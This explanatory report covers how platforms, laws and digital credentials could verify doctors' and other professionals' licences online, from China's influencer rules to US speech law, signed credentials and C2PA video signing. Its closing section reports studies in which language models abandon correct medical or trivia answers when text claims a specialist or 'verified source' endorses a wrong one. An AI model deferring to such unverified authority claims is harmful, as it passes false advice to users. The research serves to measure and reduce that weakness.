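The September 2026 campaign was due to last two months. Its targets include people who invent job histories and certificates to pose as doctors, lawyers or teachers, and people who use AI to impersonate public figures, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办部署开展“清朗·整治短视频虚假人设乱象”专项行动* (2026). Platforms can't excuse such videos because they are labelled as fictional or AI-generated. In Pennsylvania, Character Technologies relies on much the same excuse for its chatbots.

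### How platforms carry out the checks

WeChat, one of China's largest livestreaming platforms, requires specified certificates from anyone who wants to stream about law, medicine or finance. People who register as doctors or nurses must also show that they work at a Level 3 Grade A hospital, the top tier in China's classification. Those who register as medical researchers need national-level medical awards. Bilibili, a video site, accepts certificates with written consent from the relevant institution. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has required people in finance to be on record with the regulator as practitioners in securities, funds, futures or trusts, according to Zhengzhou Daily (2022).

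WeChat's hospital rule excludes many people who would pass a licence check, such as a nurse at a small-town clinic. Perhaps WeChat chose it because a large hospital can confirm who works there. But a certificate uploaded by the applicant is only a copy, and an accredited American hospital would not accept it as verification. A letter from an institution, which Bilibili uses, is closer to primary-source verification if Bilibili contacts the institution to confirm it. The holder check is easier for Chinese platforms because the law already requires them to register users' real identities.

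Some creators avoid the checks. In 2022 a Zhengzhou Daily reporter searched one platform for "finance" and found that most of the top accounts had verification marks, but some unverified accounts were livestreaming about investments. Four years later the regulator was still complaining that creators used vague keywords to get round the qualification requirement. A supplement seller might talk about "nourishing the heart" and never mention heart disease. Google has a similar problem when a scammer's advertisement doesn't look financial.

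### What enforcement has achieved

The largest enforcement figures that Chinese officials publish have little to do with qualifications. The figures in the table come from Cao, Li's *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (2026), and IT之家's *抖音：全面取消 6888 名“理财师”认证* (2026).

| When | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| March to May 2023 | A national campaign closed more than 66,600 accounts and removed 1.41 million items | Rumours and illegal accounts in general, before the 2023 notice |
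| Announced in May 2026 | Authorities penalised more than 98,000 accounts | Missing sources, missing AI labels and unmarked fiction |
| Announced in September 2026 | Douyin cancelled all 6,888 of its "financial planner" verifications | Stricter qualification standards |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Douyin acted against more than 45,000 items and 1,000 accounts | Several kinds of financial violation |

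The 98,000 accounts were penalised for reasons other than posing as experts without qualifications. The cases Li describes include AI videos of dogs cooking and staged scenes of delivery drivers facing discrimination. MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026) gives the same reasons for the penalties.

Douyin's 6,888 cancellations are the clearest figure about qualifications. Douyin withdrew the whole category, so the figure doesn't show how many of these planners had misled anyone. The withdrawal does suggest that Douyin had been giving out a badge on evidence it no longer considers good enough.

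Reports of other enforcement don't give totals. Annie Lab describes a 2024 campaign in which the authorities treated unqualified livestreamers as impersonators. In October 2025, Beijing's internet regulator told platforms to block accounts impersonating lawyers, doctors or financial experts, and it published the accounts' names.

None of this shows whether misinformation or impersonation fell, and there appear to be no studies that do. Fudan Development Institute's *How to Make Medical Science Popularization More "Reliable"* (2025) covers 14,706 doctors' accounts and more than 150,000 videos, but it is about how doctors take part in health education, and it was published barely two months after the August notice. There appear to be no published results from the September 2026 campaign. The regulator evidently thought fake doctors and lawyers were still common enough to need a campaign four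 years after the code.

A researcher could test the effect of the August 2025 notice fairly simply, because it tightened the rules for health but not for law. The researcher would count the fake experts in the most-viewed videos on both subjects from before and after the notice. If the share of fakes fell in health but not in law, the notice probably helped.

### For and against a compulsory check

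The main advantage of China's approach is that it applies to people who would never volunteer for a check. On YouTube, a fake doctor can post without the label, and viewers have to notice that it is missing. Under the August notice, a fake doctor who posts health content without passing a check is breaking the rules. Under that rule, the TikTok account behind the "thermometer leg" deepfake would have needed proof of a medical job before it could post, even though the doctor it impersonated was real.

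Supporters also argue that viewers can't check qualifications themselves. Rituparna Patgiri, a sociologist in India, told Times Higher Education that influencers go viral quickly and nobody checks whether what they say is scientifically valid. Deng Pei, a Beijing lawyer, made a similar argument to Zhengzhou Daily in 2022 after seeing unqualified people misinterpret the law online.

The same rule also stops honest people from speaking. A patient who has managed diabetes for 20 years may know more about living with it than many doctors, but doesn't work at a hospital. Specialists in fields that don't license practitioners have the same difficulty. Platforms would also have to decide where a patient's story ends and "professional" medical content begins, and a cautious platform will probably delete too much. Theodore Jun Yoo, a historian in South Korea, said that even people who respect formal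 credentials would worry about who decides what counts as "qualified".

In China that worry is justified, because the qualification rules come in the same documents as rules on political speech. The 2022 code bans 31 kinds of behaviour, including "hyping sensitive issues" (Global Times, 2022, *China bans 31 misbehaviors by livestreamers*). Further rules, which took effect on 1 September 2026, ban "maliciously collecting and rehashing negative information" (Zheng, 2026, *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies*). A journalist who compiled a hospital's past scandals might break that rule, whatever their qualifications. In *讓中國自媒體都能改造成黨國的「微喉舌」*, the Taiwanese politics professor 洪 (2023) argues that the 2023 notice was meant to tame independent accounts, which had been the first to reveal nearly all the major social scandals of recent years.

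A licence doesn't protect critics from punishment either. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist who had warned fellow doctors about a new respiratory illness. He would have passed any licence check, but a strict rule limiting doctors to their own specialty might have stopped him from discussing pneumonia at all.

### Why American law stands in the way

American courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its subject or message. The government must then prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Courts are even harder on a law that allows one opinion on a subject and forbids the opposite one.

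For years, some lower courts made an exception for licensed professionals because they considered a therapist's or adviser's words part of their professional conduct. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the US Supreme Court largely rejected that reasoning for treatment that consists only of talking. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged a Colorado law that banned counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. She objected only to its effect on talk therapy, not to its ban on physical methods. The lower courts had treated the therapy as conduct and asked only whether the law was reasonable.

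On 31 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles. It held that the law restricted her speech based on viewpoint, because she could help a young client accept being gay but could not help the client try to change. It sent the case back to the lower courts, which must apply a much tougher test.

The Court relied on two earlier cases. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned statements that California required pregnancy clinics to make, and the Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a category with less protection. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned lawyers, doctors and others who wanted to give expert advice to groups on the US terrorism list. The Court demanded tough scrutiny there too, although the government won. So a state can still win such a case, but it needs strong reasons.

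A Chinese-style rule would differ from Colorado's because it would restrict speech on a subject without openly favouring an opinion. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law of this kind would raise a "different and more difficult question". But she was discussing speech in doctors' and counsellors' offices, where there is a patient to protect. Even Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented, stressed that Chiles was treating minors and "not speaking in the ether". A video for strangers is much closer to that kind of speech than to treatment.

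An older case, *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), supports the same conclusion. The federal securities regulator tried to stop a man who had lost his registration as an investment adviser from publishing financial newsletters. The Supreme Court ruled for the publisher because the law on advisers exempted genuine publications. Three justices would have held that the Constitution protected him because he wasn't advising any particular client. Most health influencers could make the same constitutional argument.

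Critics think *Chiles* goes too far even for treatment. According to a SCOTUSblog commentary, a state could probably still forbid therapists to advise patients to commit suicide, but only if the law passed the courts' toughest test. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the ruling will affect other laws on medical practice. The majority suggested malpractice claims as a remedy for harmful advice, but these require an injury and a duty of care. Someone who follows advice in a video is usually not the speaker's patient, so they may have nobody to sue.

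European countries have more freedom to restrict health advice, because the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on speech that are necessary to protect health. But each restriction must be proportionate. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland for restraining a scientist who claimed that microwaved food was dangerous. A general ban on unlicensed health advice would probably also have trouble passing the proportionality test.

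### Banning false claims to a licence

A law against falsely claiming a licence is much easier to defend than a law against unlicensed advice. It would stop the patient with diabetes from claiming to be an endocrinologist, but not from talking about insulin. It doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about medicine, and a breach is as easy to prove as a chatbot's false claim. *Chiles* also doesn't affect the long American tradition of punishing fraud, and it describes licensing laws as traditionally dealing with qualifications.

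In the United States, free-speech law limits which false claims a state can punish. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, even if the liar gained nothing. Congress replaced it with a narrower law against lying about medals to get money or another benefit. A state law modelled on the replacement would cover an invented cardiologist who sells supplements, but not a comedian playing a doctor. It would also miss a seller who gives dangerous advice as a "wellness coach" without claiming to have a licence.

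Governments could go further and require platforms to check only the accounts that claim a licence. Bajarin, who opposes government-run credentialing for the United States, still wants "real accountability" for platforms that let creators call themselves experts without proof. American platforms would probably challenge this requirement in court, arguing that it interferes with their own speech, and it isn't clear who would win.

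A requirement for advertisers might be legally safer, because *NIFLA* allows the government more freedom to require plain facts in commercial speech. A state could require any advertisement that presents someone as a doctor to give their full name, licensing state and licence number. That would help expose an invented doctor with a common name, such as "Dr Julia Mitchell", but not a deepfake of a real doctor, because its maker could copy the doctor's number.

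## How could a licence become a digital credential that a speaker can prove?

A licence number is public, so anyone can copy it. A verifiable credential would be harder to copy. It is a digitally signed statement, such as "this person is a licensed physician in Texas", linked to a secret key on the professional's phone. A licensing board would sign the statement, and a platform could check the signature with the board's public key. The main technical standards exist, and a few professional bodies already issue similar credentials. But large social media platforms don't appear to ask for them, and a professional can still lend one to somebody else.

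### From the board to the platform

Suppose Dr A wants to prove to a video platform that she is a licensed doctor. The process would work like this:

1. The board compares Dr A's face with an identity document and matches her to her registry entry. This stops a stranger from collecting a credential in her name.
2. A wallet app on her phone creates a pair of keys. The private key stays in a secure chip, so a thief can't copy it from the phone's ordinary storage. The board receives only the public key.
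3. The board writes a statement containing her licence details and her public key, and signs it with its own private key. If anyone changes "nurse" to "physician" afterwards, the signature fails.
4. Dr A keeps the signed statement in her wallet. She can show it without asking the board each time, so the board doesn't learn where she uses it.
5. The platform sends the wallet a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
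6. Dr A unlocks the wallet with a fingerprint or PIN. The wallet signs the challenge and the platform's web address with her private key, then sends the signature and the credential to the platform. A person who has copied only the credential can't produce this signature. Including the address stops a fake website from passing her answer on to the real platform.
7. The platform checks both signatures. The board's signature shows that the board made the statement, and the wallet's shows that the person answering controls Dr A's key.
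8. The platform checks whether the board has suspended the licence since it signed the statement. Otherwise Dr A could continue to use a credential that was genuine when she received it.

The challenge has to be new. Otherwise, an impostor could record an old answer and replay it, because the signature would still be valid. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same risk in a login system for AI software by making the holder sign a fresh challenge each time.

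The process moves identity proofing, the hardest part of the holder check, from the platform to the board. The board could do it once, so each platform wouldn't have to repeat it. Someone would still have to pay the boards, which would gain little from doing this work.

### A Texas medical licence on a phone

The table shows what a hypothetical credential for a Texas medical licence might contain and what Dr A would reveal to get a label on an account in her own name.

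| Field | Dr A's credential | Does the platform see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Texas Medical Board | Yes |
| Licence type | Physician, full licence | Yes |
| Name | Dr A's full name | Yes |
| Expiry date | 31 August 2027 | Yes |
| Licence number | Her Texas number | No, unless the platform wants to link to her registry entry |
| Date of birth | Her date of birth | No |
| Photograph | The picture the board checked | Only if the platform compares it with a live face |
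| Public key | The key created by her wallet | Yes, always |
| Position in the status list | 48,213 | Yes, always |

Suppose the board suspends Dr A in March 2027. It can't delete the credential from her phone, and both signatures would still pass, so it updates a status list, a string of zeros and ones with one digit for each credential. The board changes her digit, number 48,213, from 0 to 1, then signs and publishes the new list. EU Digital Identity Wallet's *Annex 1 Definitions* describes a similar list for European credentials, which the issuer, or a trusted party acting for it, publishes.

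The platform downloads the whole list, so the board can't tell which doctor the platform is checking. A list with one bit for each of the 1.2 million doctors and physician assistants in FSMB's file would take up 150 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A platform could download it every day and remove Dr A's label soon after her suspension. If the platform checked her only when she opened the account, the label would stay up after she was suspended.

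A suspension should not make Dr A's earlier videos look forged. If she signed a video in January, the signature still shows that she approved it then. The platform could label it "licensed when signed, suspended since March 2027", which would be more informative than removing every mark from it.

The board also needs a way to cancel Dr A's credential if she loses her phone but keeps her licence. The status list published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, can distinguish permanent revocation from temporary suspension. Platforms should still word the notice carefully, since "credential revoked" could suggest misconduct when a doctor has only lost her phone.

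### Showing one field and hiding the rest

Selective disclosure lets Dr A prove one fact from her credential without revealing the others. She can't just delete her date of birth, because that would make the board's signature invalid. The board can avoid this problem by signing a hash of each field instead of the field itself. A hash is a short code calculated from data. The same data always gives the same code, but nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the data.

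Before hashing a field, the board adds a long random number known as a salt:

hash(salt, field name, value)

The board signs the list of hashes and gives Dr A's wallet the salts and values separately. To prove Dr A's licence type, the wallet sends the platform the signed list, plus that field's salt, name and value. The platform hashes those three items together and looks for the result in the list. If Dr A had changed the value from "nurse" to "physician", the result would not be there. The platform sees only hashes for the remaining fields.

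Without the salt, the platform could guess the hidden values. A century contains about 36,500 possible dates of birth, and an ordinary computer could hash them all in less than a second. With a 128-bit salt, the computer would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts for every date.

Platforms can recognise a credential even when its holder hides some fields, because the board's signature, the list of hashes, the public key and the status-list position are the same each time. If Dr A proved her licence under her own name on one site and anonymously on another, the two sites could compare these details and identify her. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) explains that this problem affects both of the main formats planned for Europe, including the one that uses salted hashes. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) likewise treats data protection as weaker when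 a check makes people's activities easier to link.

The board could instead give Dr A a batch of copies, each with its own salts, key and place in the status list. Her wallet would use each copy once, so two platforms would have nothing to match. But as Porcelli points out, this doesn't help if a platform shares its records with the issuer. Here the issuer is the board, which has power over Dr A's career. With 30 copies for each person in FSMB's file, the status list would also grow from 150 kilobytes to 4.5 megabytes, and the board would have to change 30 digits to suspend one doctor.

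A zero-knowledge proof could protect her better, because the wallet could prove that it holds a credential signed by the board, and that the licence type is "physician", without sending the signature or the hashes. This is already the preferred method in the EU's age-checking system. But in a paper last revised on 31 October 2026, Porcelli says nobody can yet deploy a reusable proof of this kind for the EU's main identity credential.

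Linkability matters little to Dr A if she always posts under her own name, because anyone can already match her accounts. It matters more to a nurse who criticises her hospital anonymously but wants readers to know she is a nurse.

### Signing the video

A credential shows who controls an account, but the message check needs evidence about a particular video. One way to provide it is to use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Software that follows the standard attaches a signed record to a picture, recording or video. The record can describe how someone made and edited the file and whether they used AI. It also contains a hash of the content, so if someone later replaces Dr A's face or words, the hash no longer matches the file.

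The basic C2PA signature comes from the camera, app or company that made the record, and doesn't identify the speaker. The Creator Assertions Working Group, a related project, has written an extension that adds a person's identity. With it, Dr A can add a second signature covering the video's hash, or an intermediary can check her identity documents or social media accounts and sign a statement linking her to the file. The intermediary could also check the credential issued by her board and include her licence in the statement, which would connect the video to the registry.

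The person who made the deepfake of the Auckland eye surgeon could not have produced her digital signature, but they could have signed the video with their own key or left it unsigned, and most viewers would not have noticed.

Real videos can lose their records too. Platforms usually compress uploaded videos, which changes the files, and many discard the attached record. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that it wasn't real, but its notice was in the video's description. Filming a screen also creates a new file without the original's record.

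A platform could avoid part of this problem by checking the record before compressing the video, then attaching a new record that refers to the old one. Publishers can also mark the picture with an invisible watermark that links to a stored copy of the record. A watermark can survive some compression and re-recording, but a forger may damage it. A forger may also copy it into another video, so software that finds a watermark still has to compare the video with the original.

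A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of a fake, and getting more doctors to sign would solve only part of the problem. Suppose real doctors sign 80% of their videos, but half the copies people see of those signed videos have lost the signature. Then 40% of genuine copies are signed and 60% are not. If there is one fake for every genuine copy, and no fake carries a doctor's signature, the chance that an unsigned copy is fake is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.6), or 62.5%.

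| Real videos signed at the start | Copies that keep the signature | Chance that an unsigned copy is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 51% |
| 80% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 95% | 81% |

In this example, persuading the last 20% of doctors to sign helps much less than persuading platforms to keep the signatures.

Without waiting for her colleagues, a doctor could ask the board to publish a note beside her entry saying that she signs all her videos, or that she never appears in advertisements. A missing signature would then be better evidence that a video is fake. Similarly, the owner of an email domain can tell other mail systems to reject messages that fail its checks. If Perumal's entry had such a note, a platform that found Perumal's name in an unsigned advertisement could hold the advertisement for review. The platform would still have to look for doctors' names or faces,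 which a forger could leave out or change slightly.

### Where this stands in December 2026

The basic standards are finished. W3C published version 2.0 of its verifiable credentials standard and the status list in May 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published the salted-hash method later that year. In autumn 2025, Chrome and Safari began letting websites request credentials from a phone wallet. Firefox did not yet allow this, and Safari supported only the format used for mobile driving licences.

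The EU has the largest plan to put such credentials on people's phones. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet. When the largest platforms require users to log in, they must accept the wallet if a user asks to use it, but they don't have to display anyone's profession.

The deadline for the wallets is 24 December 2026, and most countries will miss it. Three of the 27 EU countries had delivered one by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). On 2 December a Latvian official said practically no country would be ready on time and expected the wallet in the first half of 2027 (Daily Baltic, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*, 2026). The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. Germany is closer.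 It has about 40 partners and plans to launch on 2 January, according to Liang's *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* (2026).

A 2026 progress report from the Council of the EU is more positive. It assesses 42 recommendations on digital policy and finds "significant progress" on only one, the wallet. But it counts as progress that every member state is developing a wallet, and a doctor can't use one until it is available to install.

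The eIDAS Semantic Task Force lists "Professional qualifications, titles and licences" among the regulation's attributes. Where a public-sector source holds such data, countries must let approved companies check it electronically when the user asks, according to Better Regulation's *Article 45e Verification of attributes against authentic sources* (2024). The deadline is the same as for the wallets.

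A medical regulator doesn't have to issue the credential itself, because a doctor could ask an approved company to check the register and sign a statement that she is licensed. The statement must identify the company and the country where it is established (Better Regulation's *Annex V Requirements for qualified electronic attestation of attributes* (2024)). This could spare small regulators from building their own systems, but the arrangement depends on how well the company matches the person to the register. It is less useful for professions without a public register.

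An EU pilot, DC4EU, included checks on the qualifications of professionals moving between countries, according to GÉANT's *Policy & Regulatory*. The checks were meant to help them work abroad, where an employer or regulator asks for proof once. The same credential could support a label on a video platform, though no large platform seems to offer this yet.

From 24 December 2026, European rules will also require anyone who wants to request a credential from a wallet to register first, as Porcelli explains. The wallet can then check who is asking before Dr A shares anything. But a viewer at home can't ask her for proof, and a small health forum may not bother to register. In the EU's age-checking system, a dedicated provider gives users anonymous proofs of age, and the websites that accept them don't have to register. Another provider could do the same for licences.

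The wallet's privacy is still in dispute. *Report on the Architecture of the EUDI-Wallet* (2025), a study for the German consumer federation vzbv, found that the specification fell short on security and privacy and needed "a major revision". The designers have since changed the specification, but digital rights groups were still warning in September 2026 that the wallet could make people easier to track (Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026)).

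No American medical board appears to issue a verifiable credential that a doctor could use on social media. Some professional bodies elsewhere have similar systems for narrower purposes:

- The Law Society of British Columbia, which licenses lawyers in that Canadian province, has issued digital member cards for the provincial government's wallet app. Lawyers can use them to get access to court records online.
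- Germany's medical chambers issue doctors with an electronic card that can make legally valid signatures. Doctors use it to sign electronic prescriptions.
- France's health agency offers clinicians a phone version of their professional card, linked to the same national register that YouTube uses for its label.

These systems show that professional bodies can connect a licence to a secret key for large numbers of people. They work partly because lawyers and doctors need the card for tasks such as sending a prescription to a pharmacy. But a doctor can already post videos without proving that they hold a licence.

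### Wrong, stolen and borrowed credentials

A valid signature doesn't make the signed statement true. If the registry is wrong, the board will sign the mistake and platforms will accept it. In *Privacy-Preserving AI-Enabled Decentralized Learning and Employment Records System*, Xu, Namazi and colleagues (2026) present a design for digital transcripts and job records. Their security argument explicitly assumes that institutions sign correct credentials, that the original records are authentic and that nobody has compromised the user's device.

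The last assumption often fails, because people lose phones. A thief who watched Dr A type her PIN can use her wallet, though one who doesn't know the PIN probably can't. The board can't cancel the credential until Dr A reports the theft, and anything the thief signs before it is cancelled will look genuine. Malicious software on her phone could also show her one request while getting her to approve another.

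Lending is harder to prevent because the real professional cooperates, and it can go unnoticed for a long time. Peggy Randolph, a social worker licensed in Florida and Tennessee, worked for the online therapy company Brightside Health from January 2021 to February 2023. The company assigned her hundreds of clients for video therapy. In February 2023 she took leave after her wife died, and a client then complained that the wife had been providing the therapy. The wife had no licence or training in counselling, according to the Tennessee Board of Social Worker Licensure's *Consent Order*.

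Brightside concluded that Randolph had shared her login. Randolph denied knowing that her wife had used it or treated clients, but she had received the pay for those sessions. KFF Health News' *Fake Therapist Fooled Hundreds Online Until She Died, State Records Say* quotes a Florida investigation report that describes a "coordinated effort" in which the wife saw online patients while Randolph treated others in person. Both states dropped their investigations after Randolph gave up her licences, so the public record is limited. Brightside would not say how many patients the wife had seen, but it reported that an unauthorised person had accessed the data of 767 people. Tennessee fined Randolph $1,000 and charged her up to $1,000 more in costs.

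A patient who looked up Randolph during those two years would have found a valid licence. A wallet would have made the impersonation harder, because a password alone would not have been enough. Randolph's wife would have needed Randolph's phone and PIN, or Randolph would have had to approve each login remotely. If Randolph had been willing to help in either way, the cryptography would have worked correctly, but patients would still have seen the wrong person on screen.

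Showing each patient the photograph from Randolph's licence record before the first session might have helped more, because the patient could have compared it with the person on Brightside's video call. This wouldn't stop someone using software that changes a face live on video, but it would make casually lending a licence to a spouse much riskier.

Wallet records could also help a board investigate. If Randolph's phone had approved hundreds of logins while she was seeing patients elsewhere, she would have had trouble explaining them. But the same records could make an innocent person look guilty if a relative had secretly learned their PIN.

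People also lend credentials for money. Porcelli lists people who rent out their own proofs as a threat to a system that checks whether website visitors are human. An earlier network, Idena, had this problem when paying "puppeteers" got hold of users' keys. Doctors have more to lose, since in Tennessee they can be disciplined for letting someone else use their licence to treat patients. But a doctor who lets a supplement company write and sign posts in her name may not think of it as lending her licence, and the board may not either. The posts would pass the message check because she approved them, even if she never read them.

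### Who decides which issuers count?

A fraudster can invent a fake "Texas Board of Medicine", generate a key and sign as many credentials as he likes. The signatures would be mathematically valid. A platform rejects them only if it has a list of trusted issuers and the fake board isn't on it. Governments, professional bodies or platforms could keep that list.

| Who keeps the list | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
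|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | The EU's trusted lists of approved providers | Public supervision and legal responsibility | The list stops at the border, and a government could remove a body it dislikes |
| Professions | A list of medical boards' keys kept by FSMB (hypothetical) | FSMB knows which board licenses whom | Each profession and country needs its own list |
| Platforms | Bluesky's trusted verifiers | The platform can add or remove an issuer quickly, worldwide | Each platform makes its own choices and may change them for commercial reasons |

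The EU Digital Identity Wallet's *Annex 2 High Level Requirements* requires a company that receives a credential from an approved provider to check the credential's signature against a government's trusted list. A separate EU project has a Trusted Issuers Registry on a shared ledger, which can hold the status of organisations' credentials. The European Commission leaves the status of individuals' credentials with the issuer so that the ledger contains no personal data.

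A government could recognise FSMB's list, and a platform could import it along with lists from other countries. Importing lists seems better than leaving each platform to choose among hundreds of regulators, because a platform has little reason to find the correct nursing board for a small country. The platform would still need its own process for countries where the government controls the medical regulator and uses it to punish critics.

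A good list should also record what each issuer may vouch for. The Texas Medical Board should be able to vouch that someone is a Texas physician, but not that they are a lawyer in Ohio. Browsers generally let any certificate authority they trust vouch for any website, and this has caused trouble. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued themselves more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, mostly in Iran.

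Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, although Dutch government websites used its certificates. If hackers stole the Texas board's signing key, platforms would face a similar choice. Rejecting the key would stop the false credentials, but it would also remove the label from every Texas doctor until the board issued new credentials. Boards could limit the damage by using separate keys for different years or groups of doctors, so that platforms could reject one key and still accept the rest.

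## How could an AI assistant check a credential before passing on advice?

An AI assistant could look up a doctor in the right registry before repeating the doctor's advice, but assistants don't appear to do this routinely. A lookup would expose many invented doctors but few deepfakes of real ones. Language models also already give extra weight to professional titles, so a confirmed licence might lead them to give bad advice even more weight.

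### What happens to "Dr A" today

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a supplement lowers blood pressure. The assistant searches the web and adds text from some of the results to the model's input. If one result quotes "Dr A, cardiologist", the model receives those words in the same form as the rest of the page. It may give them less weight because the page sells the supplement or better sources disagree. But it can write a complete answer, with a link to Dr A's advice, without anyone having checked that she exists.

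Some medical assistants reduce this risk by limiting their sources. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a version of ChatGPT that can draw on peer-reviewed studies, public health guidance and clinical guidelines. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors, licenses content from leading journals. Neither has much need for a supplement seller's website. A general assistant can't avoid such pages as easily, because people ask it about videos they have just watched.

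Assistants can already search one relevant registry. In January 2026 Anthropic announced health care connectors that let its assistant, Claude, use outside databases. Fortune (2026) confirms that one of them covers the NPI registry, the federal list of health care providers' billing numbers. According to Anthropic's *Using the NPI Registry Connector in Claude*, the connector can test a number's check digit without contacting the registry, retrieve the record for a number, and search by name, place or specialty.

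The connector is useful for finding a provider, but it isn't enough to answer some of Anthropic's sample requests. In one, the user asks Claude to look up an NPI and say whether the provider is "actively licensed". In another, the user asks it to verify that "John Smith, MD" is a licensed oncologist in Texas. CMS warns that an NPI doesn't ensure that its holder has a licence, so a careful assistant would use the record only to find the Texas licence number, then check that number with the Texas Medical Board. It would also have to work out which John Smith the user meant.

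All Claude subscribers can use the connector, but each user or organisation has to switch it on. Anthropic aims it at people such as hospital administrators, recruiters and compliance officers, who ask for particular lookups, which is different from checking every doctor Claude comes across on the web.

Other services blur the difference between an NPI and a licence more seriously. Signal Loom AI's *VeriSign for Medical Credentials* offers a lookup that AI agents can use. Its sample response begins "verified: true", but the method listed further down is a search of the NPI registry. An agent that read only the first line could easily report the doctor's licence as verified.

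### Checking that the user is a clinician

Several assistants check the person asking the question instead of the person giving the advice. OpenEvidence requires a National Provider Identifier (NPI) to sign up. About 650,000 American doctors use it, according to company figures in Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). The CU Anschutz library, at the University of Colorado's medical campus, tells doctors, nurses and pharmacists to verify their credentials by entering their NPI. Medical students enter their school and graduation date instead.

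A typed NPI doesn't show who typed it, because anyone can look up a doctor in the public registry and copy her number in a few seconds. The service can confirm that the number belongs to that doctor, but the person who typed it could be her receptionist, her patient or a stranger.

Other services ask for more. Doximity, a professional network for clinicians, finds a person's profile by name or NPI, then asks questions to confirm their identity. A stranger would probably fail these questions, but a spouse might pass. ChatGPT for Clinicians requires an NPI and a licence that an outside company can verify. It is unclear from OpenAI's instructions whether that company also checks the applicant against an identity document.

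A weak check may be good enough for OpenEvidence, since a patient who gets in with a borrowed number mostly gains access to medical answers. The main loser might be a drug company that paid to advertise to doctors. The same check would be dangerous if another service accepted an OpenEvidence account as proof that its owner was a doctor. The check does not work everywhere, either. *OpenEvidence outside the US*, by iatroX, a company with a rival product, reports that OpenEvidence's terms also mention other professional licence numbers but exclude users in the UK and the European Economic Area.

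### Do language models defer to professional titles?

In the largest relevant experiment, Omar and colleagues gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The false information appeared in hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted false information from the discharge notes more often than from the posts. Most of the misleading arguments the researchers added made the models less likely to accept a false claim, but appeals to authority made them more likely to accept it.

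A discharge note differs from a social media post in style and content as well as authority. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the clinician's title by changing nothing else. They gave three models 308 five-option multiple-choice questions about patients and added one sentence stating which answer a clinician had selected. The table shows how often each model chose the clinician's answer when that answer was wrong.

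| Who selected the wrong answer | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 5.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| Resident (a doctor in training) | 6.9% | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Attending (a senior doctor) | 9.1% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Domain specialist | 16.7% | 9.9% | 14.9% |

Some of these matches would have happened without a clinician's opinion. GPT-4o answered 28.6% of the questions wrongly when it was given no opinion, which is about 7% for each of the four wrong options if the errors are spread evenly. Compared with that baseline, the student had no visible influence, and the specialist raised the match rate by roughly ten percentage points. The specialist also raised it by about ten points for Claude Sonnet 5, but by fewer than four for Qwen3.7-plus.

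Deference also helped when the specialist was right, raising GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 8.8. It is reasonable to give a specialist's opinion more weight than a student's, but the models' only evidence that the opinion came from a specialist was a sentence claiming so, which anyone can write on a website.

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) reported much larger effects in some of the 11 open models it tested. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical exam questions correctly on its own. Its accuracy fell only to 52.4% when a "first-year medical student" endorsed a wrong answer, but to 18.7% when a "board-certified physician" did, and in the physician's case the model also became more certain of its answers. However, the researchers read each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the options, without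 letting it reason in writing first. Their finding that reasoning models are as easy to mislead as others may not hold when those models can reason normally.

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five models on dental and jaw X-ray cases. Their combined accuracy was only 35.5% when the prompt included a wrong diagnosis that a specialist had supposedly endorsed. The odds that a model would agree with the wrong diagnosis were 2.92 times as high as when the prompt suggested it without mentioning a specialist.

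In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), four models moved slightly towards clearly false claims as the named source became more prestigious, with the World Health Organization ranked as the most prestigious. But when a claim was absolutist, a more prestigious source moved the models further away from it.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) reports the result that matters most for licence checks. Kumar and Chopra took trivia questions that eight models could answer correctly and added a note beginning "According to the verified source", followed by a wrong answer. Seven of the models changed between 45% and 88% of their correct answers, and only Gemini-3.1-Pro resisted. A user's claim to be an expert had less effect on most of the models.

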